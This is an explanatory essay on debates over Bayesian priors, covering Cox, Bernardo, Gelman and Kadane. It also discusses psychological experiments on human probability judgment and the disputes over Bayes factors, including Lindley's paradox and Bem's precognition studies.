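In 1997, Cox gave a lecture at Groningen and handed out fourteen short questions about statistical inference. Kardaun, Salomé and colleagues printed the questions with a joint response in *Reflections on Fourteen Cryptic Issues Concerning the Nature of Statistical Inference* (2003). They called a purely personal approach "not of much value" and a purely objective one not entirely satisfactory. The statistician José Bernardo gave a Bayesian answer to each question in *A Bayesian Approach to some Cryptic Issues* (2002).

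Cox asked how useful a personalistic theory is as a basis for public discussion. Bernardo answered that if "personalistic" means subjective, it is not very useful, although it makes people's assumptions explicit. He thinks a professional answer should not depend on a personal prior. Like other objective Bayesians, he derives the prior from the statistical model by a formal rule, so that everyone who accepts the model gets the same posterior from the same data.

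The flat prior, which looks like the obvious candidate, is flat only on one scale. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable, there is an even chance that θ is below 0.5. The probability of getting two trials in a row right is θ², so there is also an even chance that this probability is below 0.25. A psychologist who started with a flat prior for θ² would give that only one chance in four. A prior meant to express ignorance about θ therefore favors low values of θ².

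Bernardo's alternative is the reference prior. He imagines repeating the experiment endlessly, until the true value is known, and measures how much information the repetitions would add to the prior. The reference prior is the one to which they would add the most. For 100 trials scored right or wrong, it is Beta(½, ½), a U-shaped curve that is highest near 0 and 1. After 60 right answers, the posterior mean is 0.599 and the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.69, much the same as with the flat prior.

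Cox also asked whether flat priors have any sound justification beyond producing approximate confidence limits. Bernardo replied that reference priors have their own justification in information theory, and that most of them aren't flat. He also argued that frequentists have a reason to use Bayesian procedures, because under certain technical conditions every admissible procedure is equivalent to using some prior, or to a limit of such procedures. A procedure is admissible if no rival does at least as well for every possible true value and better for some. The theorem doesn't determine which prior frequentists should use, though, and they can use one without believing it.

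Cox returned to the question in a 2010 chapter with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, which Mayo quotes in *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012). Cox and Mayo accept that reference priors often give answers with good frequentist properties, at least when there is only one unknown quantity. But they regard this as only a technical success, since the Bayesian has adjusted the theory to match answers that frequentists already had. They also suspect that achieving the match compromises the theory's own principles.

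The suspicion is fair if probability is supposed to measure belief. Beta(½, ½) assigns probability 0.41 to the participant being right on fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of trials, and nobody running this experiment would expect that. Bernardo also notes that the reference prior changes if the experimenter plans to stop after a fixed number of right answers instead of a fixed number of trials, but the plan wouldn't change a person's opinion of the participant's eyesight. It is therefore hard to say what the resulting posterior probability measures, unless one treats it as a good convention.

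Cox also asked whether a prior constructed after seeing the data needs separate treatment. Bernardo answered that a subjective Bayesian can work in either order, provided they do all the conditioning properly. The question doesn't arise with a reference prior, because the model and the quantity of interest determine the prior.

The subjective answer is hard to apply after the data are in, because people struggle to set aside what they have just learned. Savage had said in London that once someone knows the facts, it is harder for them to say honestly what they would have bet. Suppose a psychologist sees 60 right answers in 100 and then decides that Beta(60, 40) was the natural prior all along. This counts the same trials twice. The 95% interval shrinks from 0.50–0.69 to 0.53–0.67, and the probability that the participant is no better than chance falls from 0.023 to 0.002. A prior stated after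 seeing the data can be legitimate in theory, but readers usually can't tell whether it is. Psychologists can avoid this doubt by recording the prior before they collect data.

Mayo turns these difficulties into a dilemma, which she traces to Fisher. She asks why scientists would want priors that let background beliefs influence the assessment of a hypothesis, and why they would need priors that have as little influence as possible. An objective Bayesian can answer that even a prior with little influence yields a probability for the hypothesis, which a p-value does not. But this answer depends on what that probability means, which Cox and Mayo dispute. The best reply to the first half of the dilemma came from an exchange in 2008.

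### An invented critic and three Bayesians

In 2008 Gelman invented an anti-Bayesian critic who put Cox's complaint more rudely. The critic asked why he should believe someone else's subjective prior. If he did believe it, he could save a lot of effort by showing that person the data and asking for their posterior. He also found it suspicious that the right prior always seemed to be a mathematically convenient one, such as the beta.

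Joseph Kadane, in *Comment on Article by Gelman* (2008), replied as a subjective Bayesian that readers have no obligation to believe his prior. He has to explain why he chose it, and readers who find his reasons weak may stop reading. Kadane regards calling any analysis objective as an attempt to "bamboozle" readers into suppressing their doubts. In his view, people can establish objectively only that a given prior, likelihood and set of data lead to a given posterior. If two people start from the same inputs and get different posteriors, at least one has made a mistake.

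Kadane accepts Cox's premise that the answer varies from person to person, but denies that this is a defect. He wants analysts to find out which of their assumptions matter most. In the experiment with the discs, a psychologist could report that the probability of beating chance is 0.98 with the flat prior, 0.97 with the mild prior and 0.73 with the strong prior. Readers could then see that the conclusion holds unless they were already very confident that people guess. This addresses much of Cox's worry about communication, but it doesn't settle what a committee should recommend when its members' priors differ as much as the flat and strong ones.

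Bernardo, who also commented, maintained that Bayesian results can be objective in the same sense as standard ones, because they depend only on the assumed model and the data. Gelman's rejoinder took a position between the two. He conceded that the jibe about asking for someone's posterior exposes a serious incoherence in the subjective view, because people who could produce the coherent beliefs the theory assumes wouldn't need to calculate. He treated Bayesian inference as an ideal, and said that an analyst whose beliefs clash badly with the calculated posterior should re-examine the model.

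Gelman also answered a version of Mayo's dilemma that the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg posed in 1986. Ehrenberg asked why anyone would bother with a weak prior, and why anyone with a strong prior would collect data. He thought Bayesians whose priors were in between always avoided the issue. Gelman replied that Ehrenberg was imagining one set of data and a choice of priors, and that it is more realistic to think of one prior applied to many sets of data.

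His example is the rate of a rare cancer in about 3,000 American counties. The prior describes how the true rates vary between counties and has two parameters, α and β. If a county has y cases among n people, the estimated rate is (α + y)/(β + n). If α is 20 and β is 400,000, the prior mean is 5 cases per 100,000 people. A county with 1,000 people and one case has a raw rate of 100 per 100,000, but its estimate is 5.2, because one case in such a small county could easily be chance. A county with 4 million people and 400 cases has a raw rate of 10 and an estimate of 9.5, because the same prior has much less influence when the population is large.

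This is a good answer to Ehrenberg, and it also applies to psychologists who test many participants, some of whom complete fewer trials than others. It works because the counties themselves provide information about the prior. It helps less with a question that comes up only once, such as whether mobile phones cause tumours.

Gelman said that none of the four people who commented on his article was anti-Bayesian. In *The rise and fall of Bayesian statistics* (2025), he dates "Peak Bayes" to around 2010, after which the methods became routine.

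### Priors from earlier studies

In his rejoinder, Gelman distinguishes informative priors from subjective ones, because critics often confuse the two. A prior is informative if it favours some values over others, and subjective if it expresses someone's opinion. A psychologist who takes a prior from earlier data has an informative prior that anyone can check. Gelman's example is American football, where past games show how far results differ from the predicted point spreads.

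Not all psychologists accept the distinction. In *Bayesian estimation with informative priors is indistinguishable from data falsification*, Miguel Ángel García-Pérez (2019) argues that an informative prior expresses only the researcher's beliefs and contains no information about the parameter. The comparison with falsification has some force, because a psychologist who adopts a Beta(500, 500) prior gets exactly the same posterior as a colleague who starts from a flat prior and invents 499 right answers and 499 wrong ones.

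The comparison with falsification fails in two cases. The first is when the psychologist states the prior openly, since that removes the deception that makes falsification wrong. The second is when the earlier trials really took place, since including them just uses all the evidence. For example, Beta(51, 51), the posterior from the participant's first day, summarises 100 trials that can be inspected.

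The earlier trials may not be relevant, since the participant may have been tired on the first day, or the earlier study may have used brighter discs. If journals mostly print studies that found an effect, a prior based on them will exaggerate it. Cox saw a use for priors that summarise a large body of informal knowledge, but warned that the experts who supply them may be wrong. He also thought it unwise to merge a prior with data that contradict it. Lindley answered that in such cases a prior with longer tails, which leaves more room for surprising values, gives a reasonable compromise and a suitably wide posterior.

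### Dropping the words

Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, propose ending the argument over which methods are objective. They think it leads researchers who fear being called subjective to hide their choices or leave out relevant information. They suggest replacing "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also add stability. An analysis can have all of these virtues at once, while "objective" and "subjective" sound like opposites.

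The three ways of choosing a prior have mixed results on this list. A reference prior is impartial and easy to agree on, but Beta(½, ½) corresponds poorly to what is known about vision. A prior from earlier studies corresponds to something observable if the studies are comparable. Kadane's personal prior is transparent if he explains it, but it may have no consensus behind it. Cox cared most about consensus and correspondence to reality, so changing the vocabulary doesn't answer his objection, but it does make the disagreement more specific. Psychologists can check whether Beta(500, 500) agrees with earlier experiments, which is more productive than arguing over whether it is subjective.

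### The likelihood is a choice too

Many Bayesians reply to Cox that the likelihood also depends on judgment, and that frequentists use likelihoods too. Savage made this point in London with the example of 15 physical measurements that everyone might agree to treat as normally distributed. If the largest were as far above the second largest as the second largest was above the smallest, they would all suspect a faulty reading, so they can't have fully believed in the normal distribution. Gelman observes that there is no general principle for choosing a likelihood either, and asks where "all those logistic regressions" came from. (Logistic regression is the usual model for outcomes with two possible values.) Gelman and Hennig conclude that it is a mistake to treat the prior as the only source of subjectivity.

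The judgments involved can be badly wrong. Gelman cites evidence that physicists' confidence intervals for physical constants contained the true values less often than their stated confidence levels implied, because the models left out systematic errors. These intervals were frequentist, so priors didn't cause the problem.

Cox agreed that where a model comes from is not a trivial matter. But he argued that a model of how the data arise is an attempt to capture something about the world and can be at least partly tested, which gives everyone a reason to take an interest in it, whereas a personal prior describes the person who holds it. Gelman and Hennig mention a related argument, that even unlimited data would not determine the prior. In the experiment with the discs, a psychologist can compare the first fifty trials with the last fifty to see whether the rate was constant. But the participant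 has only one true rate, and no number of trials will show whether Beta(1, 1) or Beta(10, 10) was the right distribution for it.

This difference shrinks when there are many participants. A psychologist can estimate how their true rates vary and use the result as the prior for each person, as Gelman did with the counties. The prior then describes a population, and psychologists can check it as they can the likelihood. A few quantities, such as the average rate in the population, still need priors that the data can't supply, and Gelman says these are typically the ones to worry about.

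More data reduces the influence of most priors, as the table of posterior means shows, but it doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. If the participant learned the task halfway through, extra trials will narrow the interval, but the assumption of a constant rate will still be false.

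## How people's judgments compare with Bayes' rule, from the 1960s

While statisticians argued over whether scientists should use priors, psychologists began testing whether ordinary people reason with Bayes' rule. Ward Edwards, who wrote the 1963 article on stable estimation with Lindman and Savage, did much of the early work.

### Bags of poker chips

In one of Edwards's problems there are two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants are asked how probable it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

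The answer is easiest to find with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two likelihoods. The odds start at 1. A red chip multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so each blue chip cancels a red one. That leaves four red chips, and the odds are

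(7/3)⁴ = 29.6

which is a probability of 29.6/30.6, or 0.97. Only the difference between the two colours matters. A sample of 52 red and 48 blue chips gives the same 0.97, although it looks like much weaker evidence.

People's answers are usually too low. Edwards reported in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) that opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but not by enough. He called this conservatism and estimated that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one observation should. By that estimate, answers to the chip problem would lie between about 0.66 and 0.84.

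Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the prior probabilities, the amount of evidence and how informative each piece of evidence was. Neither the prior nor the amount of evidence affected conservatism. People came closer to Bayes' rule when each observation was less informative, as it would be if the two bags had nearly the same contents.

Edwards concluded that people understand what a single chip means but are bad at combining it with the others. Another explanation was that they underrate the evidence from each chip. They may also discount later chips out of a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory. Two newspapers that print the same rumour often have a single source, so a reader should give the second report less weight than the first. This discounting is a mistake in the experiment because the chips are drawn independently.

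Edwards saw human conservatism as a reason to use Bayes' rule more. He proposed that people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and let a computer combine the judgments.

The chip experiments were a strict test of that description because the experimenter fixed both the prior and the likelihoods, leaving the theorist nothing to adjust. Hahn cites these experiments against the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible to test, a charge that became a separate dispute in 2011.

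### A positive test for a rare disease

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and don't use Bayes' rule even approximately. One heuristic is representativeness, or judging how probable something is by how well it fits a typical case. This shortcut leaves out the base rate, or how common the thing is to begin with.

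Suppose 1% of women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If a woman tests positive, what is the probability that she has cancer?

The base rate gives prior odds of 1 to 99. A positive result is 8.3 times as probable with cancer as without it (0.80/0.096). The posterior odds are 8.3/99, or 0.084, so the probability of cancer is about 0.078.

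The question asks for the probability of cancer given a positive result, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a positive result given cancer, 0.80. Someone who used both likelihoods correctly but ignored the base rate would answer 0.89. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced physicians a similar problem about a screening test for colon cancer, where the right answer was about 5%. The physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%.

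This looks like the opposite of conservatism, since people give the new evidence too much weight compared with the prior. The task may explain the difference. People in the chip experiments watched the evidence arrive one piece at a time, while most experimenters after 1974 gave participants a written description with the numbers summarised.

### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that nobody can tell whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference without specifying what kind of input it takes. A pocket calculator designed for decimal numbers would fail a test in binary. They suggested that people are used to counting cases as they meet them, and gave participants such counts, which they called natural frequencies. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reprints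 the counts for one problem, which match the screening example.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, and 8/103 is 0.078. The calculation no longer needs a separate step for the base rate, because the counts already reflect it. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer.

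*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of twenty years of these experiments. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the average success rates as 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. That is a large improvement, but about three quarters of people still failed. Weber and colleagues found that many of them had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, the counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

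Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (1999) that critics no longer disputed the effect, only its cause and limits. Charles Lewis and Gideon Keren thought the benefit came from stating how many people both have the disease and test positive, whether as a count or a percentage. Someone told that 0.8% of all the women have cancer and test positive, and that 9.5% test positive without having it, can also divide 0.8 by the total, 10.3. On either explanation, part of what looked like a failure to reason was difficulty with the arithmetic. But if the mind were built to do Bayesian inference on counts, people should succeed more than one time in four.

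### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and it exposes an agent to a Dutch book.

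They again attributed the result to representativeness. One group of students ranked eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical person each statement described, and another group ranked the same statements by probability. The correlation between the two groups' average rankings was 0.98. Training in statistics made no difference in this version, and 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

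Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, as people might in conversation. If so, their answer breaks no law of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the question.

| Version of the question | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
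| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

They also asked physicians to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. In 91% of the rankings, on average, the physicians placed the combination of an unusual symptom and a common one above the unusual symptom alone. When asked afterwards how they had interpreted the symptoms, 60 of the 62 physicians who answered said they had taken each one to be among several, not the patient's only one.

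Critics have also questioned the word "probable", which in everyday speech can mean plausible or fitting. Someone who has just read about Linda's politics may reasonably assume that they matter to the question. To avoid the word, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't turn up without the shorter one, but its larger share of green makes it look more like the die. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

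The economists Charness, Karni and Levin later repeated the Linda experiment and reported in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (2009) that mild incentives significantly lowered the error rate. Misreading and lack of effort therefore probably account for part of the original 85% error rate. They don't easily explain the bets on the die, where the prize was real and the question was clear.

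### Sound probabilities with noise added

Other psychologists accept that the errors are real but think that sound probabilities lie behind them. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts suppose that a person judges a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, and that the person misreads each example with some small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

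With d at 0.10, the average estimate is 0.88 for a true probability of 0.97, and 0.14 for one of 0.05. Noise pulls estimates towards 0.5, which may help explain why people's answers about the chips were too low.

It can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the true probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 0.04. An example of a feminist bank teller has to match on two points, so people may misread it more often. If d is 0.15 for the conjunction, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 0.18, higher than the 0.14 for "bank teller".

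Costello and Watts tested this account with a sum in which the noise should cancel. Under the laws of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. If d is the same for all four judgments, people's average estimates should also give zero, and if d is slightly higher for the last two, the result should still be close to zero. They found averages near zero, even though the separate judgments were biased. This is good evidence that people's probability judgments have some connection with the laws of probability.

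Adam Sanborn, Nick Chater and colleagues attributed the bias to a shortage of examples rather than to misreading. In their account, a person imagines a few cases, treats them as data, and correctly uses Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior. With a flat prior, S matches among N imagined cases give an estimate of (S + 1)/(N + 2), the same calculation as for the trials with shaded discs. If people imagine ten cases for the bank teller and only five for the harder conjunction, their estimates average 0.13 and 0.17 respectively. If the two judgments use separate random samples, about two people in three would rate the conjunction higher.

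The two accounts can give the same average estimates for simple events but differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given a cloudy morning. In two experiments, the sampling account predicted people's average answers better. But neither account explains the screening problem. With ten imagined cases and a flat prior, the correct answer of 0.078 would rise to about 0.15, still far below 0.80.

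### Updating that favours good explanations

Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, suggest that people give extra credit to whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. Their data came from an earlier experiment by Schupbach with 26 people. One urn held 30 black and 10 white balls, and another held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, then drew ten balls without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far, and said how probable it was that the balls came from the first urn.

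A straight-line prediction from the correct probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in people's answers. Adding their ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90%, which was more than enough to justify the extra terms. But people may have rated the first urn a good explanation because they already thought it was probable. Douven and Schupbach avoided this problem by also trying scores calculated from the objective probabilities, the best of which reached 86%. These scores may have improved the fit only by allowing a curved relationship between the correct probabilities and people's answers.

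They also describe a rule for updating this way, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, adds a bonus if it is the best explanation, and divides by the total for all the hypotheses. After one black ball, Bayes' rule gives the first urn a probability of 0.375/(0.375 + 0.1875), or 0.67. With a bonus of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.475/0.6625, or 0.72. This rule moves opinion further than Bayes' rule does, but people in the chip experiments moved less far, so the rule can't by itself describe both sets of results.

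Douven and Schupbach think updating this way can also be rational. The experiment can't establish how people ought to reason, so they also attack the arguments for Bayes' rule as a norm.

They reply that the loss in the Dutch book for changing beliefs comes from combining an updating rule with a particular way of pricing bets. A person who uses a different principle to decide which bets are fair can update in a non-Bayesian way and still avoid the book. Even if the risk of loss were real, other gains might outweigh it. When Douven simulated learning about a coin of unknown bias, the rule with a bonus was on average faster than Bayes' rule at giving the true bias a high probability, and similar speed could let a stock trader buy earlier.

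They make a similar reply to the argument from accuracy. Bayes' rule minimises expected inaccuracy, but someone might care more about how accurate they actually turn out to be, or about getting close to the truth quickly. These aims are legitimate, but a rule that gains speed by favouring the leading hypothesis will also favour a false one when the first few tosses are misleading.

Douven and Schupbach think that whether Bayes' rule or a rule that gives extra credit to explanations is better depends on the situation and the person's goal, and they don't want people to give up Bayes' rule. They also pass on a referee's warning that conspiracy theorists see explanations everywhere, and that giving explanations extra credit would probably make things worse in their case.

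## Bayes factors and their dependence on the prior, from 2007

Nearly all the psychologists who tested whether people follow Bayes' rule kept analysing their own experiments with p-values. In 2007 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, estimated that almost no articles in one leading journal of experimental psychology used Bayesian methods. He wanted researchers to replace the p-value with the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Edwards, Lindman and Savage had recommended Bayesian tests to psychologists in 1963, with little effect.

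### The case against p-values

Wagenmakers complained that a p-value depends on results nobody observed. Suppose a measurement can take any whole value from 1 to 6, and a researcher observes a 5. One null model gives 5 a probability of 0.03 and 6 a probability of 0.01. Another gives both a probability of 0.03. Both models give the observed 5 the same probability, but the p-value is 0.04 under the first and 0.06 under the second, because they give different probabilities to a 6, which did not occur. The p-value also depends on when the researcher planned to stop collecting data, which became a separate dispute in 2014.

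A p-value also takes only the null hypothesis into account. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, compare this to accusing a lottery winner of cheating. An honest player is very unlikely to win, but a win is evidence of cheating only if it is more probable for someone who tried to cheat. And a p-value can't support the null hypothesis, because when a result is not significant, the effect may be absent or the experiment may have been too small to find it.

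The Bayes factor addresses all of these complaints. It multiplies the odds, as each poker chip did in Edwards's problem. If BF10 is 5, the data are five times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and readers should multiply their odds on the alternative by 5, whatever those odds were. BF01 is the reciprocal of BF10, so it measures support for the null. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who developed these tests, considered a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 "worth no more than a bare mention". He called one between 3 and 10 substantial and one between 10 and 30 strong.

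### A t-test with a ready-made prior

To calculate a Bayes factor, a researcher has to specify how large the effect might be if it exists. In 2009 Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues revived a test by Harold Jeffreys that includes a default assumption about effect size, and they put a calculator for it online. Few psychologists had used the test before, partly because Jeffreys is hard to read and the usual statistics programs didn't include his tests.

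Researchers use an ordinary t-test to check whether an average difference is zero. The Bayesian version uses the effect size δ, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. δ is exactly zero under the null hypothesis and follows a Cauchy distribution under the alternative. This distribution is a bell-shaped curve around zero with much thicker tails than the normal curve. Rouder and colleagues gave the distribution a scale of 1, which puts half of its probability between −1 and 1.

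To calculate BF10, a researcher finds the probability of the experiment's t-value for each possible δ, averages these probabilities using the height of the Cauchy curve as the weight, and divides the average by the probability of the same t-value when δ is zero. The unknown standard deviation has the same conventional prior under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. The calculation requires only the t-value and the sample size, and the answer doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

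This is convenient, but the researcher has now adopted a detailed claim about the size of the effect without thinking about it.

### Four priors for sixty right answers

In the experiment with the shaded discs, the probability of getting exactly 60 right answers in 100 by guessing is 0.0108. The table compares this with the probability of the same result under four versions of the alternative hypothesis, each of which spreads its prior probability evenly over a different range of true rates.

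| Range of θ under the alternative | Probability of 60 right | BF10 | Posterior mean of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0099 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.019 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.048 | 4.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

A psychologist with the flat prior would report that the data very slightly favour guessing. A colleague who expected a rate between 0.5 and 0.7 would report substantial evidence against guessing. Yet both would estimate the participant's true rate at 0.60. Savage's principle of stable estimation explains why their estimates agree, but it does not apply to the Bayes factor.

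The difference can be far larger. Gelman and Yao describe a researcher who compares a regression model without a slope to a model with a slope, and who expects any slope to be about 1. Widening the slope's normal prior from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 1,000 changes the Bayes factor about a hundredfold. If the data give a slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, the posterior mean moves only from 0.998 to 1.000, but BF01 rises from about 2.7 to about 270. The wider prior's density near 1 is a hundred times lower because its probability is spread over slopes in the hundreds, which nobody expected.

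Gelman and Yao accept the mathematics. They object that researchers often choose weak priors on the assumption that the details won't matter, when in this calculation they do. They are not convinced by a conventional prior either, because a prior is supposed to represent the actual population of effects to which the method applies.

### Lindley's paradox

In 1957 Dennis Lindley described a case in which a significance test rejects the null hypothesis and a Bayes factor supports it. Suppose a researcher measures n people on a scale with standard deviation 1. The sample mean varies around the true effect δ with variance 1/n. Under the alternative, δ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called a unit-information prior because it carries as much information as one observation. In 2007 Wagenmakers proposed using the Bayesian information criterion as a practical shortcut, which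 gives approximately the Bayes factor for this kind of prior without requiring the user to specify one.

Under the null, the sample mean follows a normal curve with variance 1/n. Under the alternative, uncertainty about δ increases the variance to 1 + 1/n. Dividing the height of the null's curve at the observed mean by the height of the alternative's gives

BF01 = √(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

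where z is the observed mean times √n. When z is 1.96, the two-sided p-value is 0.05 for any sample size. The exponential part stays close to 0.15, but the square root keeps growing.

| People | Observed mean | p-value | BF01 | Probability of the null, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.94 |
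| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 46 | 0.98 |

With 10,000 people, a mean of 0.02 is rather unlikely under the null hypothesis. But it is much less likely under an alternative that predicts effects of around half a standard deviation or more, so the Bayes factor favors the null.

Wagenmakers used a case like this against p-values. He imagined a beer drinker who tries to tell Budweiser from Heineken and is right 5,098 times out of 10,000. The p-value is about 0.05, but with a flat prior the data favour guessing by nearly 12 to 1. A critic can use the same example against the Bayes factor, because the result depends on the prior. Anyone who arranges 10,000 tastings presumably suspects that the ability is slight, and if the alternative is a true rate somewhere between 0.50 and 0.52, the same data favour ability by about 4 to 1.

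No prior on the alternative can make BF10 exceed 6.8 when z is 1.96 (p = 0.05), and the corresponding limit for 60 right answers in 100 is 7.5. Reaching either limit requires putting the whole prior on the observed value, which is illegitimate because it uses the data to choose the prior. A p-value of 0.05 therefore never amounts to evidence of 20 to 1 against the null, though many readers imagine it does.

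### Precognition

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In the first, 100 participants guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a screen. They were right on 53.1% of the trials with erotic pictures (p = 0.01). In the last two, students recalled more of the words they would practise after the memory test. Bem reported significant results in eight of the nine experiments. The article appeared in the leading journal of social psychology, and it embarrassed the field because Bem had used its ordinary methods.

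Wagenmakers and colleagues entered Bem's t-values into the default test. Only one of the ten results, from Experiment 9, gave substantial evidence for precognition (BF01 = 0.17, or almost 6 to 1 in favour). Three gave substantial evidence against it, up to 7.6 to 1, and the other six gave only weak evidence.

They also explained why stronger results would not have convinced them of precognition. A gambler who could foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a turn, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke, yet casinos still make profits. For illustration, they set the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰, and pointed out that the Bayes factors did not depend on this number.

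In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson replied that the Bayes factors did depend on another prior, the one for effect size. The default Cauchy prior gives a probability of 0.57 to effects of at least 0.8 in either direction, which psychologists consider large, and 0.06 to effects above 10. Precognition would not be in dispute if its effects were that large. Bem and colleagues instead chose a normal prior centred on zero that gives a probability of 0.9 to effects smaller than 0.5, in line with the effects psychologists usually find. The table gives BF10 under each prior, with values above 1 favouring precognition.

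| Experiment | What participants did | Default Cauchy prior | Bem's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed where erotic pictures would appear | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | Guessed which of two pictures a computer would pick | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | Judged pictures before seeing a related word | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | Repeated the task of Experiment 3 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | Chose between pictures before repeated exposure to one | 0.88 | 2.74 |
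| 6 | Repeated the task of Experiment 5 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | Did a similar task with duller pictures | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Recalled words before practising some of them | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | Repeated the task of Experiment 8 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All, multiplied together | | 0.63 | 13,669 |

Bem's data thus went from slightly favouring the null to favouring precognition by more than 13,000 to 1. A Cauchy prior narrowed in the same way gave 1,964 to 1, so the shape of the curve was not responsible. Wagenmakers and colleagues had reported that their conclusion held for a wide range of priors, but Bem and colleagues noted that the range included only wide Cauchy curves. Bem has the stronger argument here, because a prior that allows one chance in seventeen of an effect above 10 does not describe anybody's theory of precognition.

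The sceptics wrote a rebuttal but never submitted it to a journal. In its abstract, they maintain that their arguments still hold. Wagenmakers later posted the abstract on his blog, Bayesian Spectacles, in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*.

Rouder and his colleague Richard Morey objected to multiplying the Bayes factors. If the first experiment suggests an effect of about 0.2, the prior for the second should give more weight to effects near 0.2, but multiplying the Bayes factors reuses the original prior each time. In their example, four experiments had 100 people each and a true effect of 0.2. The product of the default Bayes factors favoured the null by 11 to 1, while the pooled data favoured an effect by 54 to 1. Bem and colleagues had assumed that each experiment has its own unrelated effect size, which makes multiplication valid but is an odd assumption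 about a single ability.

Rouder and Morey therefore assumed one common effect size. Bem had counted only the erotic pictures from Experiment 1, so they added the other pictures, which had shown no effect. They left out Experiments 5 to 7 because it was unclear which direction the effect should take. With the default prior, BF10 was 1.57 for erotic material, 3.23 for neutral material and about 40 for other emotional material. They considered 40 noteworthy but far too low to persuade a sensible sceptic. A Bayes factor of 40 would move someone from odds of a million to one against precognition to 25,000 to one against.

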